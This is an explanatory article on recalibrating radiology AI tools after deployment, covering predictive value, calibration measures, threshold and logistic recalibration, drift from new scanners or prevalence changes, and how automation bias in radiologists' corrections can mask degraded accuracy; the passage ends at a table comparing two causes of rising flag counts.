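# Recalibrating radiology AI from radiologists' feedback: drift, automation bias and undetected degradation

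## How a radiology AI tool scores an image and learns from its readers

Radiology AI tools analyse medical images, such as chest radiographs, mammograms and CT scans, for signs of a particular finding, like a lung nodule, a brain bleed or breast cancer. Alshahrani (2026), in *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, counted 1,614 entries up to June 2026 on the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) public list of AI-enabled medical devices, of which 1,230 (76%) fell under radiology. Each entry is a marketing authorization, so the count does not measure how many hospitals use these tools, and some products appear several times.

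A tool that performs well in one hospital may perform worse in another with different scanners, imaging protocols and patients. Awais and Rehman (2026), in *From plug-and-play to institution-calibrated radiology AI*, therefore argue that accuracy is a property of the algorithm and the institution together. One remedy is to adjust the tool after installation using the corrections radiologists make to its output in their daily work. These corrections come from the hospital's own scanners and patients, and they require little extra effort.

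The radiologist has usually seen the AI's answer before giving their own. People tend to follow automated advice even when the available evidence contradicts it, which psychologists call automation bias, so a radiologist's agreement may partly reflect the tool's influence. If the hospital or the manufacturer then adjusts the tool using these judgements, its past errors can become training data, and routine performance figures computed from the same judgements may not show the resulting loss of accuracy.

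### From image to flag

Most current detection tools are neural networks. Developers gather images with known or presumed diagnoses and adjust the network's parameters, its internal numbers, until its output matches those diagnoses as closely as possible. The trained network takes a new image as a grid of pixel values and returns a single number, the score. In *Regulating AI Adaptation*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2024) built a typical tool for detecting pneumothorax, a pocket of air between the lung and chest wall. They trained five copies of a standard network from different random starting points and averaged the five probabilities to score each chest radiograph.

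A radiology AI tool flags a case when its score exceeds a threshold, which is chosen by people rather than by the network. The mammography study *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* set the threshold at 80.99% because at that point the AI cleared healthy women about as reliably as the average first radiologist did. Any mammogram that scored higher counted as a recall, meaning the woman would come back for further tests. A different goal would have required a different threshold, but no change to the network. A score of 81% does not necessarily mean an 81% chance of cancer, because scores can be read as probabilities only if the tool is calibrated.

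### Counting right and wrong flags

An example hospital takes 10,000 chest radiographs a month, and 500 of them show the finding that its AI tool looks for. This 5% prevalence is within the range of 1% to 20% that *Autonomous chest x-ray image classification, capabilities and prospects* gives for abnormalities on chest radiographs. The tool's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%.

*Sensitivity* is the share of cases with the finding that the tool flags, here 450 of 500. *Specificity* is the share of cases without the finding that it leaves unflagged, here 8,550 of 9,500. The month looks like this:

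| | Finding present | Finding absent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 450 | 950 | 1,400 |
| Not flagged | 50 | 8,550 | 8,600 |
| Total | 500 | 9,500 | 10,000 |

A radiologist at this hospital, though, never meets "the cases with the finding" as a group. What arrives is a flag, and the useful question is how often a flag is right. That share is the *positive predictive value*: 450 of 1,400, or 32%. Two flags in three are false, although the tool is right nine times out of ten on both kinds of patient, simply because patients without the finding outnumber the others nineteen to one. In general:

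PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

At a prevalence of 1%, the same tool with the same threshold would have a positive predictive value of 8%, and at 20% it would reach 69%. Of the 8,600 unflagged images, 8,550 (99.4%) are free of the finding. The staff therefore learn from experience that most flags are wrong and that nearly all unflagged images are free of the finding, so they have little reason to doubt the 50 unflagged images that do contain it.

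Lowering the threshold would catch some of those 50 but produce more false flags, and raising it would do the reverse. To describe a tool's performance without choosing one threshold, researchers plot sensitivity against the false-positive rate (one minus specificity) at every threshold and measure the area under the curve, or *AUC*. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen image with the finding gets a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Random scoring gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1.

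Because the AUC does not depend on the threshold, a high AUC can coexist with many false alarms. In a prostate MRI study summarized in the review *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* (2026), 61 readers graded 360 examinations for suspicion of cancer, and AI assistance raised their AUC from 0.882 to 0.916. At a cut-off of grade 3 or more, sensitivity rose from 94.3% to 96.8% and specificity from 46.7% to 50.1%, so about half of the examinations without significant cancer were still graded as suspicious.

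### The true diagnosis and the stored one

All these counts require knowing which 500 patients have the finding. The best available evidence is the *reference standard*, which can be a biopsy, the course of the illness over the following months, or the consensus of experts who read the image without seeing the AI output. For most patients, a hospital's database has only weaker evidence, the *recorded label*. This is whatever diagnosis is in the patient's file, and often it is just the radiologist's report.

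Suppose the radiologists at the example hospital confirm all 450 true flags, dismiss all 950 false ones, and find 30 of the 50 missed cases unaided. The database now holds 480 positive cases, and 20 patients who have the finding are recorded as normal. The tool's sensitivity is 450 of 480, or 94%, when measured against the recorded labels, but it is still 90% against the reference standard.

Hospitals cannot close this gap by fully adjudicating every case after deployment, which Awais and Rehman call unrealistic. They suggest sampling instead from disagreements between radiologist and AI, known safety events and cases flagged by peer review. This uses scarce expert time sensibly, but it would miss most of the 20 patients above, because the radiologist and the tool agreed about them and nothing would draw attention to a patient's file unless that patient came to visible harm.

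### How the output reaches the reader

The *reader* is the clinician who interprets the image, with or without AI. Whether a reader's judgement can be used to check the AI depends on what the reader knew when forming it, which varies a good deal between products.

In *triage*, the software reorders the queue. Under the US federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces, triage software notifies clinicians that a time-sensitive image is waiting, but it may not mark a location in the image or remove any case from the queue. FDA's *Product Classification* adds that the software provides no other output from its image analysis. In one hospital deployment that *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* describes, reordering the queue cut the average time to a report from 59.9 to 47.6 minutes for CT scans that showed a clot in the lung arteries. The reader still searches the image without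 help, but a reader who got the alert knows the AI's result before opening the scan. The same review points out that trainees therefore lose the chance to look at the scan first without knowing that result.

In *concurrent reading*, the AI's marks or scores are on the screen from the start. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), which covers devices that mark or highlight suspicious regions, lists the timing, number and shape of the marks among the factors that may affect clinical performance. Concurrent display is quick, but the reader never forms an opinion of the image without the AI.

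In *second reading*, the reader interprets the images alone, then looks at the AI output and revises if necessary. According to *The Future of Breast Cancer Diagnosis in Japan with AI and Ultrasonography*, many approved products work this way. Each case yields two human judgements, the first of which is independent of the AI. That first judgement can be used to check the tool only if the software saves it before showing the AI's marks, rather than keeping only the final report. The mode is not always fixed by the product. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance*, a review of lung nodule detection, includes software that hospitals can run either concurrently or as a second reader.

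The Japanese article also describes a *first-reader* arrangement, in which the AI examines the images first and the radiologist makes the diagnosis from the candidates it picks out. Radiologists depend most heavily on the AI in this arrangement, because they may never look at a lesion that the software missed.

Many breast screening programmes have two radiologists read every mammogram, and the AI can replace one of them as an *independent reader*. *Assessing artificial intelligence in breast screening with stratified results* describes a version called the supporting independent reader, in which the AI result counts as the second reading if it matches the first radiologist's decision, and a second human reads only the cases where the two differ. *Human–AI interaction and collaboration in radiology* reports a simulation on more than 280,000 mammograms, which found that such a scheme could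 remove up to 87% of second human readings. The first radiologist's opinion stays independent as long as the AI result is hidden until that opinion is recorded. However, no second human reads the cases where the radiologist and the AI make the same mistake.

The AI can also run in *shadow deployment*, usually a trial period before launch, in which it scores every image in the background while readers work without seeing its scores. Their reports are then independent of the AI and can be used for comparison. Once the hospital turns on the display, new reports are no longer independent.

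### Four steps from score to adjusted tool

Learning from readers is a cycle, and each turn of it has four steps.

1. The tool scores the image and compares the score with the threshold. At the example hospital this produces 1,400 flags and 8,600 silences a month.
2. The reader responds, either by going along with the output or by an *override*, a decision that contradicts it. An override can dismiss a flag or add a finding that the tool missed.
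3. The hospital's systems record the response, as a click, a field in a form or a sentence in a report.
4. Somebody adjusts the tool on the strength of these records.

With the numbers assumed earlier, the readers override the tool 980 times in the month, nearly always to dismiss a flag (950 times) rather than to add a finding (30 times). The 20 cases that both the tool and the reader missed produce no override, and in the records they look the same as the 8,550 images that really were clear.

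Radiologists' feedback is not always easy to record. Some software has a button for it; the nodule review mentions a product in which users can mark nodules that the program failed to detect. Elsewhere the only record is a free-text report, from which a language-processing program has to extract the diagnosis. Awais and Rehman warn against treating such programs as infallible. González, Fuchs and colleagues (2024), in *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle*, go further and want hospitals to replace narrative reports with fixed templates. Narrative reports vary with the radiologist who writes them, so a model updated on free text would pick up shifts in reporting style along with changes in disease. They also advise keeping some of the labelled local cases out of training to use as a test set.

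A hospital can also seek out labels instead of waiting for corrections. In active learning, software selects the images the model is least certain about and sends them to radiologists to label. This saves labour, but it does not select the images on which the model is confident and wrong.

An adjustment can be as small as moving the threshold, which changes which cases the tool flags. *Recalibration* is a broader term for changing how scores translate into probabilities or flags, without changing what the network has learned from images. *Retraining* is a larger adjustment that uses new cases to change the network's parameters.

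### Locked tools, and who may change them

In most hospitals today, the fourth step does not happen automatically. A *locked* model gives the same output for the same image until the manufacturer releases a new version, whereas an *adaptive* model keeps changing as new cases come in. *AEGIS* (Afdideh, Astaraki and colleagues, 2026) describes marketed medical AI as generally locked after authorization, with any later modification subject to controlled validation and regulatory assessment. The systematic review *Governing Artificial Intelligence in Radiology* describes most FDA-cleared radiology tools the same way and adds that retraining them requires the developer. In China, according to *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives*, devices in clinical use are not allowed to learn adaptively.

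Awais and Rehman expect every hospital to test a tool on its own cases. They say a hospital may change the tool's threshold if the product's specifications and the hospital's own governance allow it, but retraining will almost always need the vendor and a regulator. A radiologist's corrections can therefore be used to adjust the threshold locally, perhaps within weeks, but they change the network's parameters only if the manufacturer collects them and builds a new version.

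Manufacturers have seldom reported retraining their devices on new data. Wu and colleagues reviewed FDA documents for 416 AI devices approved up to July 2023 and found that 101 had been updated at least once. Manufacturers reported retraining only six of them on new data. The true number may be higher, since manufacturers reported unspecified changes to the model for another 22 devices, and the count is now three years old. More recent figures suggest some change. Of the 168 devices in *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration*, all from 2024, 28 had a predetermined change control plan, which sets out future modifications so that the manufacturer can make them without a new application. Fifteen of the 28 were in radiology. At least one manufacturer has used such a plan to retrain a locked product. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer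 System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* describes an update to Fibresolve, a diagnostic tool for lung fibrosis, which had to meet the same sensitivity and specificity targets as the original.

Even a manufacturer that wants to retrain its model must choose which customers to retrain it for. When Wu and colleagues tested a pneumothorax model trained on images from the National Institutes of Health (NIH) in Maryland on images from a Boston hospital, its AUC was 0.645. Further training on 5,000 Boston images raised that to 0.883 but lowered the AUC on the original NIH images from 0.835 to 0.691. A version tuned to one hospital's cases can thus perform worse at another, which is a reason to make local versions and also a reason why a vendor with hundreds of customers might prefer not to.

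Responsibility for noticing that a tool needs changing is also unsettled. González and colleagues complained that no rule defined when an update should start or who should detect that performance had become unreliable. Two years later, Afdideh and colleagues wrote that US and EU rules still did not specify which metrics should trigger an update or a rollback.

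## Calibration and what recalibration can change

An AI tool's scores can be wrong in two ways. They may rank patients incorrectly, so that many people without the finding score higher than people who have it. This is poor *discrimination*, which the AUC measures. Or the ranking may be right but the scores too high or too low to serve as probabilities, which is poor *calibration*. Most adjustments that a hospital could make without the manufacturer change the scores but not the ranking, so they help only if the problem is calibration.

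### What calibration means

Let Y be 1 if an image shows the finding and 0 if it does not. A tool is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(Y = 1 | score = p) = p

If a model is perfectly calibrated, 20% of the images it scores at 20% show the finding, as do 70% of those it scores at 70%, and likewise for every other score. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the equivalent definition for networks that choose among many categories. They point out that practical measures can only approximate calibration, because scores vary continuously and a finite set of images contains few with any particular score.

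Good discrimination does not guarantee good calibration. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, illustrate this with two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, neither of which uses images. Tested on 2 million UK patients, QRISK2 and NICE Framingham had almost the same AUC (0.771 and 0.776), but NICE Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional 20% risk threshold, QRISK2 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, while NICE Framingham would select 206.

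Neural networks tend to be overconfident, meaning that their probabilities are too close to 0 or 1. Guo and colleagues compared a five-layer network of a 1998 design with a 110-layer one on a standard set of photographs. The deeper network classified more photographs correctly, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the two nearly matched in the older design. They think this happens because a network that already gets almost all its training images right can still reduce its training error by moving its probabilities closer to 0 and 1. *On Temperature Scaling and Conformal Prediction of Deep Classifiers* (2024) still describes overconfidence as common. Guo and colleagues tested networks on photographs and text documents, so a radiology tool may behave differently, particularly if its manufacturer has already recalibrated it.

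### Measures of calibration

*Calibration-in-the-large* compares the average score with the share of patients who have the disease. At the example hospital, where 5% of chest radiographs show the finding, the average score should be 5%. This comparison can miss serious errors, because scores that are too high for some patients and too low for others cancel out. For example, a tool that gave every patient a score of 5% would pass.

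The *calibration slope* measures whether the scores are spread too widely or too narrowly. Statisticians first convert each score to its logit, the logarithm of the odds: logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). They then fit a logistic regression to cases with known diagnoses:

logit P(Y = 1) = α + β × logit(score)

The slope β should be 1. A lower value means that the scores are too extreme, too high for high-risk patients and too low for low-risk ones. *Estimation of required sample size for external validation of risk models* defines calibration-in-the-large on the same scale, as the value of α when β is fixed at 1. This value should be 0, and a negative value means that the scores are too high on average. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for obstructed coronary arteries whose predicted risks were both too high and too extreme for new patients in Innsbruck, with an intercept of −1.04 and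 a slope of 0.63.

Van Calster and colleagues warn that an intercept near 0 and a slope near 1 do not guarantee that the scores are right throughout their range. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *Methods for Evaluation of medical prediction Models, Tests And Biomarkers*, argue that the "calibration slope" does not necessarily measure calibration, although 30 of the 40 papers they examined interpreted it that way.

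A *reliability diagram* shows which scores are miscalibrated. Analysts group the images by score, or fit a smooth curve, and plot the observed share of positive cases against the score. A perfectly calibrated tool produces a straight diagonal line. The diagram does not show how many images each point represents, and it requires a lot of data. Van Calster and colleagues cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the disease and 200 without it. At a prevalence of 5%, a hospital would have to establish the true diagnosis of about 4,000 randomly chosen patients to find 200 with the disease.

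The *expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number. For a tool that detects a single finding, with n images divided into groups by score and n_m images in group m, it is

ECE = Σ (n_m / n) × |observed share in group m − average score in group m|

Because large groups dominate the sum, the ECE can hide errors in the few images that matter most. Suppose a tool gives 9,800 images a score of 4%, and 392 of them (4%) show the finding. It gives the other 200 images a score of 90%, but only 108 of them (54%) show it. The ECE is 0.02 × 0.36, or about 0.007, which is very low even though the tool overstates the risk in the high-scoring group by 36 percentage points. The ECE also depends on where the analyst draws the boundaries between groups.

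*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, a guide to validation studies, describes two indices calculated from the smooth calibration curve. The integrated calibration index averages the absolute distance between the curve and the diagonal, and the estimated calibration index averages the squared distance. The guide advises against the widely used Hosmer–Lemeshow test, whose P value depends on arbitrary groups and does not measure the size or direction of miscalibration.

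### The ladder of adjustments

If the scores are wrong, there are several ways to change them, from a new threshold to a new network. In the table, s is the original score and q the adjusted one.

| Adjustment | Rule | What the data must determine |
|---|---|---|
| Moving the threshold | flag if s > t | one number, t |
| Shifting the intercept | logit(q) = a + logit(s) | one number, a |
| Temperature scaling | logit(q) = logit(s) / T | one number, T |
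| Logistic (Platt) recalibration | logit(q) = a + b × logit(s) | two numbers, a and b |
| Isotonic regression | q = f(s), where f is a staircase that never descends | the edge and height of every step |
| Refitting | same inputs, new weights | one weight per input |
| Retraining | new network parameters | often millions of numbers |

A hospital that only wants fewer flags can choose a new threshold without any diagnoses, by counting how many images score above each possible threshold. To aim for a particular sensitivity or specificity, it needs cases with a reference standard. *Population-wide evaluation of artificial intelligence and radiologist assessment of screening mammograms* tested two thresholds for the same tool, one that matched the first radiologist's average sensitivity and one that matched their average specificity. Changing the threshold does not make the scores more accurate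 as probabilities.

Shifting the intercept adds the same amount to the logit of every score. *Validation and Recalibration of Two Multivariable Prognostic Models for Survival and Independence*, which concerns stroke patients, recommends this when the outcome seems more or less common than in the original data. Shifting the intercept cannot correct scores that are too extreme. Temperature scaling can, because dividing every logit by a temperature T above 1 pulls the scores towards 50%. But it leaves a score of 50% unchanged, so it cannot repair a tool whose scores are all too high. For a rare finding, where most scores are far below 50%, a T above 1 would raise those scores.

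Logistic recalibration combines a shift with a change of spread. According to *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores*, the statistician Cox proposed it in 1958; machine-learning researchers call it Platt scaling. Its parameters a and b are the α and β of the regression that measures the calibration slope. Because it estimates only two numbers, it works on modest samples, but it cannot correct an error confined to the middle of the range. In *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival*, researchers checked a COVID-19 survival model on the latest 2,000 patients and updated it whenever the integrated calibration index exceeded 0.03. They chose logistic recalibration partly because it needs fewer patients than other updates, and noted that shifting the intercept alone did almost as well.

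Isotonic regression assumes only one thing about the shape of the error, that a higher score never means a lower risk. It finds the non-decreasing step function f that minimizes Σ (f(s) − Y)² over the labelled cases. With few cases, the steps follow chance variation. *Recalibration Methods for Improved Clinical Utility of Risk Scores* warns that flexible methods in general can overfit in this way. It adds that a mapping that reverses the order of any scores should not count as recalibration, because it creates a different model.

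All the methods that produce new probabilities need labelled cases the network has not trained on. Guo and colleagues also assume these cases come from the same population as future ones, so a fitted adjustment can go out of date when scanners or patients change.

Refitting gives new weights to the inputs a model already uses. This is straightforward in a regression on age and smoking history. In a neural network, the nearest equivalent is to re-estimate the last layer, which weighs the image features that earlier layers compute. Full retraining also changes those features, so it is the only one of these updates that can train a network to recognize something new. It also needs the most data; Wu and colleagues used 5,000 local images for their pneumothorax model. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity*, a study on lung surgery, notes a general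 preference for simple updates unless the local dataset is fairly large.

*Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression* applied the steps in turn to a model for early pregnancies of uncertain location, using data from more recent patients. The Brier score, an average squared error of the predicted probabilities, fell from 0.172 to 0.165 with new intercepts, to 0.158 with logistic recalibration and to 0.157 with refitting. Changing how the inputs entered the formula lowered it to 0.153, and adding the hormone progesterone as an input lowered it to 0.150. Recalibration alone achieved nearly two-thirds of the total improvement. Recalibration's share of the improvement may be different for a neural network given images from an unfamiliar scanner, where the features themselves can be unsuitable.

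### An example: prevalence doubles

Suppose the tool at the example hospital is perfectly calibrated, and referrals from a new chest clinic then raise the prevalence from 5% to 10%. Images with the finding look the same as before, and so do images without it.

Before the change, 95 images a month had a score of 20%. Of these, 19 showed the finding and 76 did not. The finding is now twice as common, so the 19 become 38. Images without the finding have fallen from 9,500 to 9,000, so the 76 become 72. The share with the finding is now 38 of 110, or 34.5%, but the tool still gives these images a score of 20%.

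An intercept shift corrects this. The odds of disease in the hospital as a whole rose from 500:9,500 to 1,000:9,000, which is a factor of 2.11. Multiplying the odds by 2.11 is the same as adding ln(2.11), or 0.75, to the logit:

logit(q) = 0.75 + logit(s)

A score of 20% corresponds to odds of 0.25. Multiplying these odds by 2.11 gives 0.53, a probability of 34.5%. The same multiplication changes a score of 2% to 4.1% and a score of 60% to 76%, and each new score again matches the observed frequency.

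The shift also changes which images the tool flags. If the hospital keeps its threshold at 20%, the tool will flag every image with an original score above 10.6%. Lowering the threshold to 10.6% without changing the scores would flag the same images, but the displayed scores would still understate the risk.

Real changes are seldom this simple. If the clinic's patients come earlier in their illness and have fainter signs, the scores of patients with the disease will fall as well, and no single shift will restore calibration. The shift also depends on the diagnoses used to calculate it. If these omit cases that the tool and the reader both missed, the new scores will be too low.

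### What recalibration cannot recover

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Applying any strictly increasing function f to the scores leaves the AUC unchanged, because f(s₁) > f(s₀) whenever s₁ > s₀. *A multiple‐model generalisation of updating clinical prediction models* makes this point about logistic recalibration, and the same is true of intercept shifts and temperature scaling. Isotonic regression can change the AUC slightly, because its flat steps give equal scores to images whose scores used to differ.

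This limits what recalibration can do for a lesion type that the network has not learned to recognize. Suppose 3,000 images at the example hospital have a score of 1%, and 30 of them show an unusual form of the disease that the network cannot distinguish from normal tissue. Any recalibration gives all 3,000 the same new score, so the hospital can flag the 30 only if it also flags the other 2,970. A reliability diagram would not reveal the problem either, because 30 of 3,000 is 1% and the scores are perfectly calibrated.

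Recalibration can improve the overall ranking of images if it adjusts scores differently for different groups. If the model gives systematically lower scores to images from one scanner than to images from another, adjusting the scores separately for each scanner changes the order of images across the two machines. The order of images from the same scanner does not change.

### Local thresholds in mammography

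Most of the imaging evidence on local adjustment comes from breast screening, where "calibrating" a tool usually means choosing its threshold. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, describes a test in a UK regional programme, where the manufacturer's preset threshold would have recalled 48.3% of women, compared with the programme's own rate of about 5%. The tool ranked examinations well, with an AUC of 0.95, so the problem was the threshold. The manufacturer then set new thresholds using 16,204 local screening examinations, including 200 with confirmed cancer. Each software version of the mammography machines needed its own threshold because an upgrade had roughly tripled the recall rate. With both thresholds in place, the tool would have recalled 13.0% of women in the remaining data. It would have flagged 277 of the 303 cancers found at screening,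 down from 298 with the preset threshold but still more than the 261 flagged by the first radiologist.

Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, estimated the harm of setting an AI's threshold on images that don't match the population it will screen. They used Swedish screening data and three AI systems, and chose each threshold so that the AI would detect as many cancers as two radiologists. When they set the thresholds on images from GE machines and applied them to images from Philips machines, false positives rose by 63% to 442% and cancer detection by 11% to 33%, depending on the system. When they set the thresholds on Philips images and applied them to GE images, false positives fell by 39% to 78%, but cancer detection also fell by 13% to 33%. Thresholds set only on women in their forties at least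 doubled the false positives in the full screening population.

Separate thresholds for each machine helped somewhat in a Swiss programme. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran a commercial tool on 22,673 mammograms from three types of machine. With one threshold for all, the tool flagged 18.6% of the mammograms, with 83.8% sensitivity and 81.8% specificity. With one threshold per machine, it flagged 12.7%, and sensitivity rose to 85.4% and specificity to 87.7%. Changing the single threshold could not have improved both, so the gain came from treating the machines differently. The figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because Blum and colleagues chose and tested the thresholds on the same mammograms, which included only 130 cancers.

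The tool still performed poorly on images from the Philips machine, where the median score of cancers found at screening was 28, compared with about 75 on the other two machines. Lowering the threshold raised the tool's sensitivity on Philips images from 65.7% to 77.1%, still well below the 94.3% that the radiologists achieved without AI. Blum and colleagues suspect that the tool's training data included too few images from this machine, although differences in image processing could also explain the gap. They conclude that a programme may need to stop using the AI on certain machines. The systems that Schurz and colleagues tested performed better on Philips images than on GE images, so which machines cause problems may depend on the tool.

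*Multi-vendor evaluation of artificial intelligence as an independent reader for double reading* reports less variation for one system, whose sensitivity ranged from 76.9% to 79.9% and specificity from 89.2% to 89.9% across three makes of machine in the UK. A hospital can therefore find out whether its tool needs a local threshold only by testing the tool on its own images.

### Retraining and continuous recalibration

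Evidence on more extensive updates comes mostly from models that do not read images. In *Machine Learning Model Drift* (2022), Ronilda Lacson and colleagues at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston updated a program that searches radiology reports for recommendations of follow-up imaging. The original program, trained on 1,000 reports from 2016, found 66% of the recommendations in reports from 2019 and 2020. Retraining it with 900 newer reports did not help. The retrained program found 54%, a difference that could be due to chance. A new model of a different type, a random forest trained on the old and new reports together, found 80%, and a similar share of its detections were correct. Only about 55 of the 485 test reports contained a recommendation, so the gain from 66% to 80% amounts to about eight reports. In comments quoted by Health Imaging, Lacson and colleagues said that recalibrating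 or refitting may be enough in other cases, and they advised trying the approaches methodically.

A hospital could recalibrate after every patient instead of occasionally. *Bayesian logistic regression for online recalibration and revision of risk prediction models* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2021) introduces two methods for doing so. Both start from the original model and revise the numbers a and b of logistic recalibration each time a patient's outcome becomes known. The simpler method, BLR, assumes that the right values of a and b are constant, while MarBLR allows them to change over time.

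Feng and colleagues proved limits on two kinds of loss. *Type I regret* is the amount by which the updated model does worse, on average, than the original would have done if left alone. *Type II regret* is the amount by which it falls short of the best series of adjustments that anyone could have chosen with hindsight. Frequent, large updates tend to increase Type I regret, and slow ones increase Type II. For BLR, the limit on Type I regret is proportional to

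(d / T) × ln(1 + T / d)

where d is the number of adjustable coefficients and T the number of patients. With two coefficients, going from 500 to 5,000 patients reduces this quantity about sevenfold. The limit holds however the data change over time. It grows with the number of coefficients, though, so it offers no useful protection for retraining a network with millions of parameters.

They tested the methods on 108,002 hospital admissions, using a model that predicts a diagnosis of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease from patient records. Without updates, the model had an average estimated calibration index of 1.526, where 0 is perfect. Continuous recalibration reduced this to 0.693 with BLR and 0.450 with MarBLR. The AUC barely changed, rising from 0.904 to 0.906 and 0.907, respectively. Combining the original model with a second one, which they regularly refitted on the accumulated data,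 raised the AUC to about 0.925.

The guarantee covers average performance over the whole period and population. A bad update can still make the model worse for a time, and small groups can gain less than large ones. In a simulation where one group made up 20% of patients, recalibrating everyone together with MarBLR left that group with a calibration index of 0.590, compared with 0.176 for the majority.

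The method also depends on knowing each patient's true outcome. Feng and colleagues suggest waiting until missed diagnoses have been discovered, or withholding the prediction for a random subset of patients so that it cannot influence their diagnosis. Radiologists normally make corrections when they read the image, after seeing the AI output, so their corrections have neither safeguard.

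## Drift in images, patients and updated models

*Drift* is any change over time in the data, in the data's relation to disease or in the model itself that can alter performance. It can also make an earlier recalibration wrong. The right remedy depends on what has changed, and using the remedy for one kind of drift on another can do harm.

### What can change

Let X be an image and Y, as before, the diagnosis. *Covariate shift* is a change in P(X), the mix of images that the tool receives. It can come from a change in the patients, such as a higher average age. In radiology it often comes from *acquisition shift*, in which a new scanner, protocol or software version makes the same anatomy look different. If the tool still ranks the new images correctly, a new threshold or a recalibration for the affected scanner is enough. Otherwise the network needs retraining.

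*Prevalence shift* is a change in P(Y), the share of patients with the disease. For example, more chest radiographs show pneumonia in winter than in summer, although the pneumonia looks much the same. An intercept shift corrects for this, as in the earlier example of the new chest clinic. P(Y | X) also changed in that example, so the categories overlap.

P(Y | X), the probability of disease given the image, can also change by itself. *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision* (2022) lists changes in clinical nomenclature among the shifts that affect medical imaging models. If radiologists stop counting lung nodules smaller than 6 mm as positive, a scan with a 5 mm nodule looks the same and gets the same score, but its correct label is now negative. Comparing images or scores over time cannot reveal this change, so the hospital needs cases labelled under the new definition.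 Recalibrating on those cases will work if the tool already gives larger nodules higher scores. If it doesn't, the manufacturer has to retrain it. Similarly, for a tool that predicts survival from a scan, a better treatment changes the probability of survival given the same scan. A tool that influences the labels radiologists record can also change P(Y | X) in the stored data.

The model changes when the manufacturer releases a new version or when an adaptive tool updates itself. Its scores can then change even if the images, patients and definitions stay the same. The hospital then has to set a new threshold for the new version or go back to the old version.

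### Acquisition shift in mammography

Even a newer machine from the same manufacturer can cause acquisition shift. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography tool on the images of 115,973 women screened in the UK in 2015 and 2016. The tool recalled 6.3% of the women imaged on an older Hologic model and 10.9% of those imaged on a newer one.

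Kelly and colleagues then ran the tool in the background at 12 London sites in 2023, using thresholds based on 2016 data. It recalled 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, compared with 3.8% and 5.3% for the first human readers. After about two weeks they changed the thresholds, and the tool's recall rates fell to 6.7% and 10.0%. The AUC was 0.98, the same as in the older data, so the tool still ranked cases as well as before and changing the threshold was a sensible remedy. At the time, though, they had to rely mainly on recall rates, which varied so much from week to week that gradual drift would have been hard to see.

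Screening programmes may wait years to learn which women had cancer. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, therefore developed a correction that needs no diagnoses. Their method, unsupervised prediction alignment, gives each score from the new scanner the value that held the same rank on the old one. A score higher than 95% of the scores from the new scanner becomes the score that was higher than 95% of those from the old scanner. If F_new and F_old are the cumulative distributions of the scores, the rule is

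q = F_old⁻¹(F_new(s))

One study trained a network on UK mammograms and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on 3,221 examinations from a Hologic machine. It then applied the network, with that threshold, to about 4,000 examinations from each of three other makes of machine. The AUC did not drop much, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially. The study fitted a correction for this shift on 1,000 examinations from each new machine, tested it on 2,500 others, and repeated this 500 times with different random samples.

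The correction largely restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity on all three machines. On the IMS Giotto machine, it also raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. The tool had been making the wrong trade-off on the Siemens and GE machines too, but correcting it hardly changed the index, which went from 0.599 to 0.594 on the Siemens machine and from 0.644 to 0.640 on the GE machine.

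As few as 250 examinations from a new machine were enough to restore the balance, and 500 gave stable results. Many screening sites collect that many in days. Roschewitz and colleagues also simulated a software update by sharpening the images. The balance changed suddenly, but refitting the method each week on the previous two weeks' examinations soon restored it.

The method reproduces the old distribution of scores, including its faults. In one comparison, it reduced the expected calibration error on a new machine from 0.29 to 0.14, close to the original machine's 0.13 but still far from zero. Like other recalibrations, it cannot fix a network's poor ranking of images from a new scanner. The researchers tested the method on stored images rather than in a working clinic. Some of them worked for Kheiron Medical Technologies, which develops mammography AI.

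Another option is to correct the image before the tool analyzes it. *Learning to Harmonize Cross-vendor X-ray Images by Non-linear Image Dynamics Correction* (2025) does this with a tone curve, which remaps brightness across the whole image. Even a small network for choosing the curve overfitted. Its test performance fell as its validation performance rose, partly because the training images covered only two of the four breast density classes.

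### One flag count, two causes

Prediction alignment assumes that the prevalence has stayed roughly the same. If the number of flags at the example hospital rises from 1,400 to 1,800 a month, the cause could be a doubling of the prevalence or a software update that sharpens the images and raises every score.

| | Before | Prevalence doubles | Images become sharper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the finding | 500 | 1,000 | 500 |
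| Correct flags | 450 | 900 | 465 |
| False flags | 950 | 900 | 1,335 |
| All flags | 1,400 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Missed patients | 50 | 100 | 35 |

If prevalence has doubled, the hospital should raise the scores by adding 0.75 to each logit, as before. If the images have become sharper, the scores are too high and the hospital should lower them.

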